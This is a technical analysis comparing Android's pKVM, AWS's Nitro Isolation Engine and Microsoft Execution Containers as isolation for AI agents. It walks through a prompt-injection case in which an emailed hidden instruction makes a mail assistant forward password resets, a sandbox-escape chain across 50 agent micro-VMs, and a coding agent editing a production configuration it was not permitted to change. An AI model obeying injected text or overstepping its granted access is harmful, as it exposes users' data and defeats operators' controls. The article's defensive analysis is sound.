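*Protected KVM on arm64*, by the Google engineer Perret (2022), describes how a guest gets a page of memory, for example to decrypt an email. Some details have changed since, but the sequence is still a good guide.

1. The guest tries to use an address with no memory behind it. The processor switches to the hypervisor, which passes the address and the type of fault to Android's kernel.
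2. The kernel chooses one of its own pages and pins it, so that it won't move the page or swap it to disk.
3. The kernel asks the hypervisor to give that page to the guest.
4. The hypervisor checks that the host has exclusive ownership of the page. The kernel therefore can't donate a page that already belongs to another guest.
5. The hypervisor removes the page from the host's table, records the guest as its owner and adds it to the guest's table.
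6. The guest tries the address again, and this time it works.

If an Android process later tries to read the page, the hypervisor returns an error, which normally kills the process. In 2022, the kernel itself could crash if a malicious program made it access such a page. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Protected KVM (pKVM)*, a system call that accesses such a page now either fails or forcibly reclaims the page after the hypervisor has filled it with zeros. In the second case, the guest may lose its work, but the host still can't read the email.

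When the guest shuts down, the hypervisor marks the guest's pages as awaiting reclaim, and the host requests them one at a time. The hypervisor wipes each page before restoring it to the host's table. It works page by page because its code can't be interrupted, and wiping all the pages at once would tie up the processor core.

A guest can also share pages with the host deliberately. Its virtual disk and network card depend on this because host programs provide both. The guest copies data into a fixed window of shared memory, which the host can read. Android can therefore read any email that the guest sends unencrypted.

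pKVM requires an IOMMU for every device that can write directly to memory, since such a device could otherwise bypass the page tables. A compromised host might also get around them by starting the guest with malicious code. According to Android's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware*, the hypervisor prevents this by loading the guest's first code from memory that the host can't change. That code verifies the guest's signed image and derives secrets unique to the guest.

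### What DEKRA examined

Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level* (2025) announced the certificate on 12 August. The certification body TrustCB lists it in its register as SESIP-2400159-01, dated 30 July. The certified product is "pKVM Hypervisor Version 14-6.1", which matches Google's name for the Android kernel branch that pairs Android 14 with Linux 6.1. pKVM is the only product the register lists at SESIP5. Most of the others are chips at levels 2 and 3.

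DEKRA, a German testing company, carried out the evaluation, which included AVA_VAN.5 and so assumed attackers with High attack potential. Google describes such attackers as skilled and well funded, possibly with inside knowledge and access. According to DEKRA (2025), its experts defined the scope with Google, then carried out kernel-level analysis using specialised tools they had built for it. The evaluation "comprised software only".

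That last detail limits what the certificate can establish about a particular phone. The register entry and the two announcements don't name a processor or list the exclusions, and they don't give the security claims that DEKRA tested. Those belong in the security target. Google's technical documents do show what the design depends on:

- a bootloader that verifies the kernel before it starts;
- firmware and TrustZone software that respect the hypervisor's record of who owns each page;
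- an IOMMU that controls every device with direct access to memory;
- a locked phone, because the owner of an unlocked one can replace pKVM itself.

The second condition is demanding because TrustZone software can have more privilege than pKVM, and Perret's slides describe some of it as third-party operating systems and "opaque blobs". A flaw in that software could expose a guest's memory even if pKVM had no bugs.

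Phone and chip makers can also add vendor modules, such as IOMMU drivers, that run at the hypervisor's privilege level. A bug in one could undermine every guarantee pKVM gives. A phone's hypervisor may therefore combine Google's code with a manufacturer's module, and neither announcement indicates whether DEKRA examined any modules. That is probably the most useful question to ask a manufacturer that advertises the certificate.

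pKVM's certificate doesn't raise the grade of the rest of the phone. The sec-certs entry *Google Pixel Devices on Android 16* lists a Common Criteria certificate dated 12 May 2026 with only AVA_VAN.1. A Pixel can therefore have a hypervisor whose design was tested against the strongest attacker on the AVA_VAN scale, while evaluators checked the wider system mainly for publicly known weaknesses.

TrustCB's register, with entries up to July 2026, lists no renewed or second certificate for pKVM. The product's name is withheld in three of the 2026 entries, but those certificates are for levels 2 and 3, not Level 5. Keysight, another testing company, says the five-year term runs from the laboratory's report, so the existing certificate should last until about mid-2030. Google plans to require Android manufacturers to use isolation technology of the same level for some security operations, but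 its announcement gives no date.

The pKVM code has changed since it was certified. Android ships pKVM and the kernel in one file, so each kernel update also replaces the hypervisor's binary. The version in standard Linux differs more from the certified one. Linux's documentation still describes it as experimental and lists IOMMU protection and the guest firmware as unimplemented. An earlier edition also listed processor register isolation as missing, but developers have since added it. Someone who enables pKVM on an ordinary Arm server should not expect the protections of the certified Android version, especially against a compromised device driver.

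### Protecting the workload, or protecting against it

pKVM's distinctive guarantee protects a guest from its host. A bank might use it to keep a payment key safe on a phone full of malware. Someone who runs an agent usually has the opposite worry, because the code inside the virtual machine may be hostile and everything outside needs protection from it.

pKVM does some of both. According to Android's documentation, the isolation is mutual, so a guest can't read the host's memory without permission. This is the older half of the bargain, which ordinary KVM already provided. But memory is only one way for a guest to harm its host, and several of the other defences lie outside the hypervisor.

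| Attack | Main defence | Where the defence runs |
|---|---|---|
| Android reads the guest's memory | Second set of page tables | pKVM |
| The guest reads Android's memory | Second set of page tables | pKVM |
| The guest exploits a bug in a virtual device | Sandbox around the device | Android |
| The guest uses too much processor time | Scheduler, which can stop the guest | Android |
| Android refuses to run the guest | None | – |
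| The guest misuses access that someone gave it | None | – |

The third attack matters most for an agent sandbox. A program called crosvm, which runs as an ordinary Android process, provides the guest's virtual devices. Its developers wrote it in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and sandboxed the devices to protect the host's kernel. Android's kernel also handles interrupts for the guest. Google's architecture guide calls that code an "untrusted part of the hypervisor" because a guest's secrets stay safe even if the code is malicious. But the host must trust it. A hostile guest that exploited a bug there might take over Android even while pKVM kept every page table correct. Other protected guests would still be safe from the compromised host, but the user's photos and messages would not.

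The public statements about the certificate don't make clear whether the security target covers protecting guests from Android, protecting Android from guests, or both. It almost certainly covers the first, which is pKVM's purpose, and may well cover the second, because the same tables enforce both kinds of memory isolation. A target named "pKVM Hypervisor" is less likely to include crosvm or Android's part in the isolation. A buyer can find out by checking the security target for SESIP's optional claims about resistance to software attackers, and whether the attacker in those claims is the host, a guest or both.

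Android's design also assumes that the guest's code is known in advance. Only images signed by Google or the device's vendor can start, so an app can't bring its own kernel. Inside the guest, security rules prevent programs from executing data as machine code. These restrictions suit a guest that protects secrets, but they fit less well with a coding agent, whose sandbox exists to run unreviewed code. They also wouldn't stop an approved interpreter from running a harmful script.

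### An assistant with the user's mail token

Google's announcement says the certificate positions Android to support on-device AI that works on "ultra-personalized data" with the highest assurances of privacy and integrity. DEKRA also names local AI models as a use. For a model that reads private data and returns an answer, the claim is reasonable with respect to Android's access to the guest's memory. But the certificate doesn't cover any AI model or what a model does with the data, and pKVM doesn't protect copies of the data outside the guest. For example, if an assistant summarises photos from the phone's gallery, malware that controls Android can still read them directly from the gallery.

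In a harder case, suppose an assistant runs in a protected virtual machine and holds a token that lets it read and send the user's mail, and an attacker takes over Android's kernel. On an ordinary phone, the attacker could copy the token from memory and use it from another computer until the user or the mail provider revoked it. If the phone's hardware and firmware meet the design's conditions, pKVM blocks that theft, which is the sort of protection the certificate supports.

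The token still has to reach the guest safely. If the user types a password into an Android screen, the compromised system can record it. It would be better for the guest to prove its identity to the mail provider's server with the certificates its firmware creates. The provider could check them and then send the token over an encrypted connection that ends inside the guest. The guest can also encrypt its disk, but according to Android's documentation, individual blocks have no protection against rollback, so a hostile host might restore an old part of the assistant's list of blocked senders.

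An attacker who controls Android may not need the token, because the user's requests reach the assistant through Android's screen and keyboard. Normally, only one Android service can open a channel to a guest, but that restriction fails once the host is compromised. The attacker could then ask the assistant to forward the whole inbox, and the assistant would have little way to distinguish that request from the user's own. This would make the assistant a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate access for someone who lacks it. pKVM guards against a similar attack by checking every request that could lead TrustZone to access a guest's memory on the host's behalf. It can do this because it tracks who owns each memory page, but it can't check whether the user wants to send an email.

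The easiest attack does not target Android itself, so an attacker with no technical skill can get past a system certified against the most capable attackers. The attacker emails the user hidden instructions for the assistant to forward any password-reset messages. If the assistant obeys, it uses its own token and its normal connection to the mail provider, so an egress filter on the host would detect only traffic to an approved address. No memory page changes owner improperly.

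Isolation from the host also makes this attack harder to notice. The host of an ordinary virtual machine could inspect the assistant's memory or record its tool calls before they are encrypted. pKVM prevents the host from inspecting memory, and the host can record unencrypted tool calls only if the assistant cooperates. Android can still stop the guest at any moment, but it must decide when based on encrypted traffic and whatever the assistant chooses to report.

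## AWS Nitro Isolation Engine: a proved boundary between virtual machines

Amazon uses a design similar to pKVM's in its data centres, but supports it with a machine-checked proof instead of a laboratory's certificate. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, called instances, through its EC2 service. Different customers' instances can run on the same server, and a small program called the Nitro Isolation Engine keeps them apart. AWS announced it in December 2025 and released it in June 2026, when InfoQ (2026) described it as the first formally verified isolation in a major public cloud. It is always on in instances that use Amazon's Graviton5 processor, an Arm chip with 192 cores.

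AWS also sells several ways to run AI agents. The proof concerns the boundary between virtual machines that the engine manages, so it helps keep two agents apart only if that boundary separates them, and in many common arrangements it doesn't.

### A hypervisor that has to ask

AWS has used its Nitro Hypervisor since 2017. The hypervisor was small because AWS had moved networking and storage onto separate computers in the same enclosure. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, it still contained business logic, device drivers and AWS-specific features. Its developers had not designed it for verification.

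Engineers therefore moved the isolation code into a new component, following Rushby's idea of a separation kernel. The engine runs beneath the rest of the hypervisor. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, says the engine mainly controls the second set of address translation tables, the same hardware feature that pKVM uses to hide a guest's memory from Android. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that it controls all access to guests' memory, processor registers and devices.

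The larger hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, what resources they get and when they run, but it no longer has the privilege to carry out those decisions alone. To give a new guest memory, for example, it must make a hypercall, which is a request to the more privileged engine below it. The engine checks the request before acting on it, and wipes memory before another guest can use it. A bug in the hypervisor's scheduling code could still delay a guest or stop it running, but should not expose the guest's memory.

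The research precedent is SeKVM, a version of Linux's KVM from Columbia University that Shih-Wei Li and colleagues presented in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021). They split KVM into a small core that protects virtual machines and a much larger part that the core does not trust, which let them prove security properties of the whole hypervisor by verifying the core. Mulligan names SeKVM and seL4 among the projects that inspired the engine. AWS divided its commercial product the same way, but wrote the engine from scratch with verification in mind.

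### What the proof establishes

The models and proofs come to about 330,000 lines, according to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who described the work at a 2026 conference on theorem proving. In December 2025 the figure was about 260,000. As with seL4, the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks every step. According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, much of the total consists of specifications, which describe the Graviton5 architecture, the code of the hypercalls, their correct behaviour and the security properties.

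The engineers wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of the programming language Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. Each verified function has a contract. Its precondition describes the states in which the function may run, and its postcondition describes the state it must leave behind. To check a contract, the prover works backwards through the code and calculates the least restrictive starting condition that guarantees a correct result. For the expression x + y, the sum must not be too large for the computer to store. The proof must then show that the contract's precondition guarantees the calculated condition.

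In one of AWS's examples, a guest's virtual processor requests that the engine turn it on. Only a running processor can make a request, so this one must already be on. The specification requires the engine to return the error "AlreadyOn" and change nothing else. The second requirement is harder to test, because a faulty engine might return the right error but also overwrite another guest's registers, and a test that checked only the error would miss this. The proof would fail for such an engine because the specification describes the whole system state.

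The contracts use separation logic, a notation for stating which parts of memory a piece of code may use, so that the proof can treat the rest as unchanged. They also require every function to finish. Together these proofs establish several properties:

- functional correctness, so each verified operation behaves as its specification requires;
- memory safety, which excludes errors such as buffer overflows;
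- the absence of runtime errors that would stop the program;
- termination, so no verified operation can run forever.

AWS proves two security properties separately. Integrity means an operation on one virtual machine does not affect the private state of another. Confidentiality means a virtual machine's private state stays hidden, except for permitted disclosures. The engine's locks, which stop several processor cores from changing the same data at once, have their own proofs in two other tools, Iris and Verus, so the full argument depends on more than one prover.

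### Confidentiality with two registers

The definition of noninterference given for seL4 compares a system's whole history with a version from which the forbidden actions have been deleted. AWS uses a version that checks one step at a time. Write s ≈ t if an observer cannot tell state s from state t. Suppose one step of the system turns s into s′ and t into t′. Leaving permitted disclosures aside, the requirement is:

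if s ≈ t, then s′ ≈ t′

Amazon Science illustrates this with two machines, A and B, each with a public register and a private one. An observer can see only the public register. Suppose the public register holds 0 in both machines, while the private register holds 0 in A and 1 in B. The observer can't tell the two machines apart.

Now both machines run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds 1. The public register still shows 0 in A, but it shows 1 in B. The observer can work out the private value, so this step violates confidentiality. If no step can do this, no sequence of steps can either, because each step starts from two states that look the same to the observer and leaves them looking the same.

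The same test works for recycled memory. A guest might shut down and leave a password in a page of memory that the hypervisor then assigns to a new guest. The test compares two copies of the server that differ only in that password. The engine wipes the page before the new guest gets it, so the new guest reads the same thing in both copies. Without the wipe, it would read a different password in each.

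A useful guest has to disclose some information, however. The hypervisor can't schedule a second virtual processor, for example, without knowing that the guest asked for one. AWS's theorem therefore allows certain "declassification flows" and requires that nothing else gets out. An outside reviewer should read the list of allowed flows as closely as the proof, because a longer list would make the theorem easier to prove but less useful to customers.

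### What the proof leaves out

Mulligan's announcement said that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but later accounts are narrower. According to Saidi, the verification covers the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues say it also covers power management, some utility calls and part of the code that handles failed memory accesses. They list two important parts as future work: PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller, which signals to a guest that a device needs attention.

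The missing proof for devices is probably the more serious gap because isolation, as with seL4 and pKVM, depends on restricting devices that have direct access to memory. The missing proof is not evidence of a flaw, and AWS still tests the code it has not verified.

The proofs also assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct, so they have no counterpart to seL4's binary correctness proof. AWS's engineers generated executable programs from their specifications and used them to test whether the engine behaved the same way. These tests make a mismatch less likely but don't rule it out.

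None of the properties that Chong and colleagues list concerns timing, so side channels need a separate argument. AWS addresses this risk mainly through how it allocates hardware. Under the general policy in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, instances never share the small caches closest to a processor core, or the threads that run on it. This prevents some of the best-known timing attacks, but guests on one server may still compete for other resources, such as access to main memory. Amazon Science refers readers to a separate whitepaper for the proof's scope and assumptions. Customers with secrets that might leak through timing can check whether it makes any formal claim about timing.

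The engine is part of the sixth generation of Nitro, and Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reported that AWS unveiled Nitro V7 on 1 December 2026. Saidi promises that AWS will maintain the proofs as it adds features, but they rest on a specification of Graviton5, so a customer on a later processor should ask which version the proofs describe.

### Who has checked it

An outsider with the files could check the proof quickly. Amazon Science reports that an ordinary laptop checked it in half an hour when it was about a quarter of a million lines long. The reviewer's main task would be to decide whether the specifications match the processor, whether the observer in the theorem can see everything a real attacker can, and whether the permitted disclosures are acceptable.

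AWS has not reported any such review of the engine. Saidi says the company plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. AWS has already released AutoCorrode, its general tools for reasoning about Rust, but these do not include the engine's proofs.

The outside review that AWS cites is a 2023 study by the security company NCC Group, listed on a slide about independent validation in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026). The study examined the architecture of the wider Nitro System and supported AWS's security claims, including that AWS staff cannot access customers' data. NCC Group finished it about two years before AWS announced the engine, so it can't count as a review of the new code.

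Academic researchers have had some contact with the work. Chong's co-authors include Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, though as an author he is not an independent reviewer. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, a tutorial at the programming languages conference PLDI 2026, let participants practise on examples from the proofs. AWS is more open about its hypervisor than most cloud companies are about theirs, but for now customers have to rely on AWS's word for the specifications.

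### Fifty agents in one instance

Agents often need a fresh sandbox for each session, and a full EC2 instance can be an expensive way to provide one. Firecracker, an open-source program from AWS, creates micro-VMs instead. According to its website, each micro-VM starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, so thousands can fit on a server. Firecracker relies on KVM for isolation and emulates only five devices, which leaves a hostile guest little to attack.

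AWS sells a managed version called Lambda MicroVMs, aimed partly at AI agents. A session can keep its memory and files for up to eight hours and pause when idle. In a comparison of cloud providers, InfoQ (2026) reported that each session has a dedicated virtual machine and shares no kernel with the others, and concluded that code that escapes a container in one session "cannot reach another session or the host". This depends on Firecracker and KVM working correctly. An attacker with an exploit for either could still get out, and Firecracker has no equivalent of the engine's theorem to rule this out. Wilson claims in the slides that Firecracker has the same "security-first approach", under the words "Same Rigor, Broader Impact", but the 330,000 lines of proof cover only the engine.

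Customers can also run Firecracker themselves. Suppose a company runs 50 coding agents, each in its own micro-VM, inside one Graviton5 instance that supports nested virtualization, meaning virtual machines within a virtual machine. One agent installs a malicious package planted by an attacker. The package takes over that agent's kernel, then exploits a flaw in KVM to take over the Linux system that runs the micro-VMs. It can then read the memory of the other 49 agents and copy their credentials.

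The isolation engine can work perfectly throughout the attack. It treats the instance as a single virtual machine and has no record of which agent owns which page inside. It still stops the attacker from reading other instances on the server, which protects AWS's other customers. But only KVM and Firecracker separate the company's agents from one another. SeKVM's proof doesn't apply here, because it covers a modified research version of KVM, not the standard one beneath Firecracker.

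A bare-metal instance, which gives one customer direct access to a whole server, leaves the agents in the same position. The Stack reported that users of Kata Containers, another micro-VM system, needed bare-metal instances to run it on Amazon's service for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. A bare-metal server does not need the Nitro Hypervisor to divide it into instances, so the customer's own hypervisor is the only software boundary between agents. AWS's verification of its hypervisor does not strengthen that boundary.

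### Nitro Sandboxes

AWS narrowed this mismatch in November 2026 with Nitro Sandboxes, which give individual container workloads their own virtual machines and can be turned on with one line of configuration. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes each sandbox as a Firecracker micro-VM. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) explains that a sandbox runs beside the instance that launched it, not inside it. The sandbox takes its memory and processor time from that parent instance, while the Nitro Hypervisor keeps the two apart. It therefore does not depend on the same layers as the fifty agents above.

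Nitro Sandboxes could put the proved boundary between individual agents if the parent instance uses Graviton5. The engine controls access to guest memory on those machines, so it should also control access to a sandbox's memory. It is less clear whether the theorem covers every operation involved, such as moving memory from a parent to a sandbox and back. On other processors, the Nitro Hypervisor still protects the sandbox, but without the engine or its proof. Cross (2026), in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*, reports that the feature works on most Nitro-based instance types, so many sandboxes probably run on machines the proof doesn't cover.

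| Where two agents run | Main software that separates them | Does the engine's proof apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Graviton5 instances | Nitro Isolation Engine | Yes, for the verified operations |
| Containers in one Graviton5 instance | The instance's Linux kernel | No |
| Firecracker micro-VMs in one Graviton5 instance | KVM and Firecracker in the instance | No |
| Separate Lambda MicroVMs | KVM and Firecracker on AWS's host | No |
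| Nitro Sandboxes with a Graviton5 parent | Nitro Hypervisor, including the engine | Probably in part |
| Nitro Sandboxes with another processor | Nitro Hypervisor without the engine | No |

InfoQ reports that the sandboxes can't use a graphics processor directly, and that a parent can host at most five sandboxes per virtual processor. On chips that run two threads per core, sandboxes get half the computing power, perhaps because AWS avoids letting two guests share a core.

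Customers must also choose between two modes. Isolated mode protects the parent and neighbouring workloads from hostile code in the sandbox, which is the usual concern with a coding agent. Confidential mode also protects the sandbox from whoever administers the parent. In this mode, AWS's key service can withhold a decryption key until the hypervisor supplies cryptographic evidence of the code running inside the sandbox. That evidence can confirm that an approved agent program started, but it doesn't cover the instructions the agent later reads in an email or a web page.

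Neither mode stops an agent from making unwanted network connections, as Cross points out, so customers still need to limit outgoing traffic separately. They also need to keep powerful credentials out of the sandbox, because the engine can't protect credentials from model-written code in the same sandbox. Cross describes one option, an identity that only allows the agent to call an AI model. A broker for other credentials could run in a second sandbox, and on Graviton5 the engine would help protect those credentials from the agent's code.

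## Microsoft Execution Containers: an agent sandbox and its claimed boundary

Microsoft designed Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) with AI agents in mind, whereas Google and AWS built their isolation layers for virtual machines of every kind. MXC is an open-source library that a developer builds into an agent's runtime. The developer lists the files, network destinations and parts of the user interface that a piece of code may use, and MXC has the operating system enforce the list. It became generally available on 7 October 2026 and runs on Windows, Linux and macOS. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), GitHub's coding agent Copilot CLI uses MXC to confine generated code, and NVIDIA's OpenShell, another agent sandbox, builds on it on Windows.

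The assurance behind MXC is a promise from Microsoft rather than a certificate or a proof, and Microsoft has changed its statements about that promise twice in a year.

### From a policy to a running process

Suppose the agent fixing the date parser needs to write to the project folder, read the programming tools and download from one package server, but doesn't need the clipboard. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) uses the source code of the June 2026 preview to trace how MXC turns such a policy into working limits.

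On Windows, MXC uses a process container by default. It first gives the test runner its own identity through AppContainer, the Windows facility for restricted processes. A new AppContainer can access almost nothing, and MXC adds only the access in the policy. MXC then creates the test runner in a suspended state and limits its use of the clipboard, simulated keystrokes and other parts of the user interface before letting it run, so the limits apply from the program's first instruction.

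MXC has three ways to apply the file rules, and it uses the strongest one available on the machine:

- a new Windows function that accepts the whole policy and builds the sandbox itself;
- a Windows broker that checks the container's access to each file;
- changes to the permissions on the user's own files, which MXC has to undo afterwards.

The standard June build left out the broker, so a machine without the new function went straight to changing file permissions. If MXC stopped before undoing those changes, they stayed in place until it next started. Two computers with the same policy and the same "process container" setting could therefore rely on quite different code.

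Session isolation runs the agent under a separate Windows account. That account has no automatic access to the user's profile, settings or stored secrets, so MXC has to share the project folder with it. Sharing was risky in the preview because Windows applied each permission to everything beneath the chosen folder, so a careless request to share a whole drive would have given the agent access to everything on it. The developers added a filter that drops requests for drive roots and system folders. They called it an "emergency mitigation", and their comments list alternative spellings of a path that would get past it. Holmwood also found that a Windows component Microsoft had not yet released, rather than MXC, set the agent account's privileges.

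The virtual machine options provide stronger isolation. Windows Sandbox starts a disposable copy of Windows, although the preview reused it between runs, so one script could leave something behind for the next. NanVix, a micro-VM, works on copies of the permitted files and writes the changes back only after the program exits normally. Hyperlight, another micro-VM, returns to a clean snapshot before each run.

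On Linux, MXC uses Bubblewrap by default and can use LXC containers instead. On macOS, it writes a profile for Seatbelt, the built-in tool for restricting processes.

### Why one policy gives unequal protection

SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents* described MXC as "hypervisor-backed", but that description applies only to its virtual machine options. The default process container shares the Windows kernel with every other program on the computer. Bubblewrap and Seatbelt also rely on a shared kernel, so all three provide weaker isolation than a micro-VM.

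The mechanisms also differ without an exploit. If the developer's policy doesn't mention the folder of login keys, an AppContainer can't read the folder, because nobody granted access. The preview's Linux code, by contrast, first made the whole file system available read-only and then added the policy's exceptions, so the test runner could read the keys unless the developer had listed the folder as forbidden. Holmwood describes the Linux profile as denying access by default, but the code printed in the same article supports that only for writing.

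Network rules varied even more. If the policy allowed connections only to the package server, the Linux version directed programs to send their traffic through a filtering proxy. A well-behaved package manager would comply, but malicious code could connect directly. On macOS, Seatbelt can't filter by host name, so a policy that listed permitted hosts allowed connections to any host. On Windows, the source code contained firewall rules tied to the container's identity, but Microsoft's README listed host filtering as unsupported. None of the three defaults could dependably enforce the rule against hostile code.

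Some of this improved before the full release. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, an independent set of notes on the product, reports that the October documentation describes working rules for forbidden folders on Windows. On Linux and macOS, a program that ignores the proxy now can't connect to anything. The macOS version still can't apply rules for individual hosts itself, but it now rejects them with an error, and the documentation suggests putting the host list on the proxy. This is safer because a developer who sees the error can fix the policy, whereas the preview accepted the list and left the network open.

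In the June code, "stable" meant that a developer could use a mechanism without switching on experimental features, so the label doesn't establish which mechanisms are strong. The proposal to relabel Seatbelt, *Promote seatbelt from experimental to stable* (richiemsft, 2026), lists local tests as its validation, and all of them passed. Such tests can show that the feature works as its developers expect, but they fall far short of a high-level evaluation, in which specialists spend weeks or months trying to break a product.

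### A promise, a warning and a deletion

Microsoft made its clearest promise to defend the security boundaries around agents before MXC was public. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows*, published on 16 October 2025, introduced the agent workspace, a contained environment in which an agent has its own account and desktop. The workspace would run Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks and types in ordinary applications. Microsoft said the workspace rested on "recognized security boundaries that Microsoft will defend" under its longstanding servicing criteria, its rules for deciding which flaws to fix.

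The workspace boundary left plenty of useful data within the agent's reach, because during the preview the agent would have access to some of the user's standard folders, such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures. Microsoft warned in the same post of prompt injection through documents. An agent that followed an injected instruction could find a tax return in another of those folders without crossing any boundary.

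In June 2026, the README for the MXC preview was far more cautious. Microsoft wrote that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" because the library was known to generate some policies that allowed too much. Crabbox's *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*, the documentation for a tool that runs commands in MXC, also told users not to treat MXC as a production security boundary yet.

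The two statements are compatible because the 2025 promise was about the separation Windows enforces between accounts and sessions, while the 2026 warning was about profiles, the sets of permissions MXC passes to Windows to enforce. Windows can maintain that separation and still let the agent's account read the whole drive if MXC has shared the drive with it.

According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, the developers removed the warning on 6 October 2026, the day before the first stable release. None of the mechanisms changed at the same time. The improvements to folders and proxies suggest that Microsoft had done some of the work it promised, but removing the warning did not declare a boundary. The launch post, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), says that containment "is designed to prevent" an unauthorised change whatever the model or its tools attempt. This describes a purpose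 but doesn't commit Microsoft to treating every failure as a vulnerability.

### What Microsoft undertakes to fix

Under its servicing criteria for Windows, Microsoft intends to fix a flaw with a security update for supported versions if the flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, the company may leave it for a future version of Windows.

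A boundary in this sense separates code and data with different levels of trust. Microsoft's list has long included the kernel, processes, AppContainer sandboxes, user accounts, logon sessions and virtual machines. It has excluded the line between an administrator and the kernel, as well as Windows Server containers that share the host's kernel. Microsoft also recognises "defence in depth" features, which make attacks harder, but it does not commit to fixing a flaw that only bypasses one of these features.

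Microsoft's promise for an AppContainer depends on the permissions the container has received. If a flaw in how Windows checks those permissions lets the test runner read the login keys, the runner has broken the boundary and the promise applies. If MXC grants access to the keys by mistake, Windows has done what MXC requested. Microsoft may well fix the mistake in the library, but the Windows criteria don't clearly oblige it to. The overly permissive policies in the preview were mistakes of this second kind.

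The table pairs each mechanism with the nearest boundary on the Windows list. The pairings are inferred from how the mechanisms work and are not Microsoft's own.

| Mechanism | Nearest Windows boundary | Main gap in the promise | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process container | AppContainer sandbox | Permissions that MXC grants by mistake | Stable, default on Windows |
| Isolation session | User account and logon session | Folders shared too broadly | Experimental in the June preview |
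| Windows Sandbox | Virtual machine | MXC's own software for managing the machine | Experimental |
| NanVix and Hyperlight on Windows | Virtual machine | Micro-VM software outside Windows | Experimental |
| Bubblewrap and LXC on Linux | None | Linux and the tools have other maintainers | Stable |
| Seatbelt on macOS | None | Apple maintains the mechanism | Stable |

A company that deploys one agent on all three systems therefore relies on three different parties for fixes. It can report a broken AppContainer to Microsoft as a Windows vulnerability. If the flaw is in Seatbelt itself, Microsoft can only change how MXC uses it or wait for Apple to fix it.

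### Where the Windows certificate stops

Windows 11 has Common Criteria certificates, but they are poor evidence for MXC's claimed boundary. Microsoft has generally had Windows evaluated against the US protection profile for general-purpose operating systems, which covers areas such as logins, file permissions, encryption, updates and startup integrity. The profile requires only AVA_VAN.1, the lowest level of vulnerability analysis, and has no requirement to contain hostile code written by an agent. Because the profile requires exact conformance, a security target can't simply add one.

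The MXC library is almost certainly outside the target of evaluation. Developers build it into their applications, so it isn't part of Windows. Neither Microsoft's June announcement nor the preview's README mentions a certificate for MXC.

It is less clear whether certification covers AppContainer, which comes with Windows and whose code may lie within the evaluated product. But the profile gives the laboratory little reason to test whether an AppContainer can contain a determined attacker. Of the newer mechanisms, session isolation needed a test build of Windows in June, and the function that builds a whole sandbox from a policy still had "Experimental" in its name. A certificate for an earlier build can't cover either of them. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer should check its security target for any claim about AppContainer.

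### The case for enforcement by the operating system

*Microsoft Execution Containers* argues that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". In the post's example, a company asks a coding agent to update its website. The agent needs to change the site's code and may need to read the production server's configuration, but it should not edit that configuration. It might still conclude that an edit is the quickest way to finish. A read-only rule in the operating system would block the edit whatever the agent concluded, which is also why NVIDIA wants limits enforced beneath the runtime.

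Such limits could also reduce the need for per-action approval. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes the same trade-off for a different Microsoft agent, which looks after cloud systems. Human review makes the agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials make it more autonomous but less safe. Microsoft addressed this by moving control out of the model and into the runtime around it. MXC can move control further down, to a level that generated code can't rewrite. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* still allows for human confirmation of sensitive actions.

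The protection depends on what the developer puts inside the container, which can be generated code alone, the plugins and tools, or the entire agent. If only the generated code goes inside, the runtime keeps the user's full permissions. An injected instruction could then cause the runtime's file-editing tool, which runs outside the container, to change the server configuration. Code inside the container cannot change the policy that confines it, but the runtime that writes the policy may be able to.

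Writing a good policy is difficult too. MXC has an audit mode that records what a trusted tool uses and turns that record into a policy. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, audit mode switches the sandbox off for that run, so the project warns against using it on untrusted code. Recording works well for a compiler that opens the same folders every day, but an agent may need something different on its next task. A policy loose enough to cover every task might allow most of what an attacker wants. In *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, Millward (2026) reported in October that companies would "soon" be able to manage the process containers centrally through Intune, Microsoft's device management service.

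### A guardrail against accidents?

*Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* recommends treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not as a boundary against a determined attacker. It also notes that GitHub's documentation calls Copilot's local sandbox a lighter form of isolation, and that the virtual machine options remain experimental.

Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News also criticized the sandbox. Simon Willison, a software developer, wanted finer network controls on macOS and noted that a rival sandbox from Anthropic supports lists of permitted domains using the same underlying tools. He called uneven enforcement a universal problem for software that puts one interface over several technologies. Another commenter had almost no confidence in the code, which he thought read as if a language model had been told to make things work by any means. A third counted about 350,000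 lines of Rust, though someone replied that at least half were comments and tests. One person claimed to have escaped the sandbox but offered no evidence when asked.

Willison's objection is the most useful because anyone can check it against the documentation. Suspicion about the code's style is weak evidence either way, and a reported escape with no details is weaker still. The supporters also had a reasonable case, since configuring sandboxes correctly on three systems is hard and most developers who tried it alone would probably do worse.

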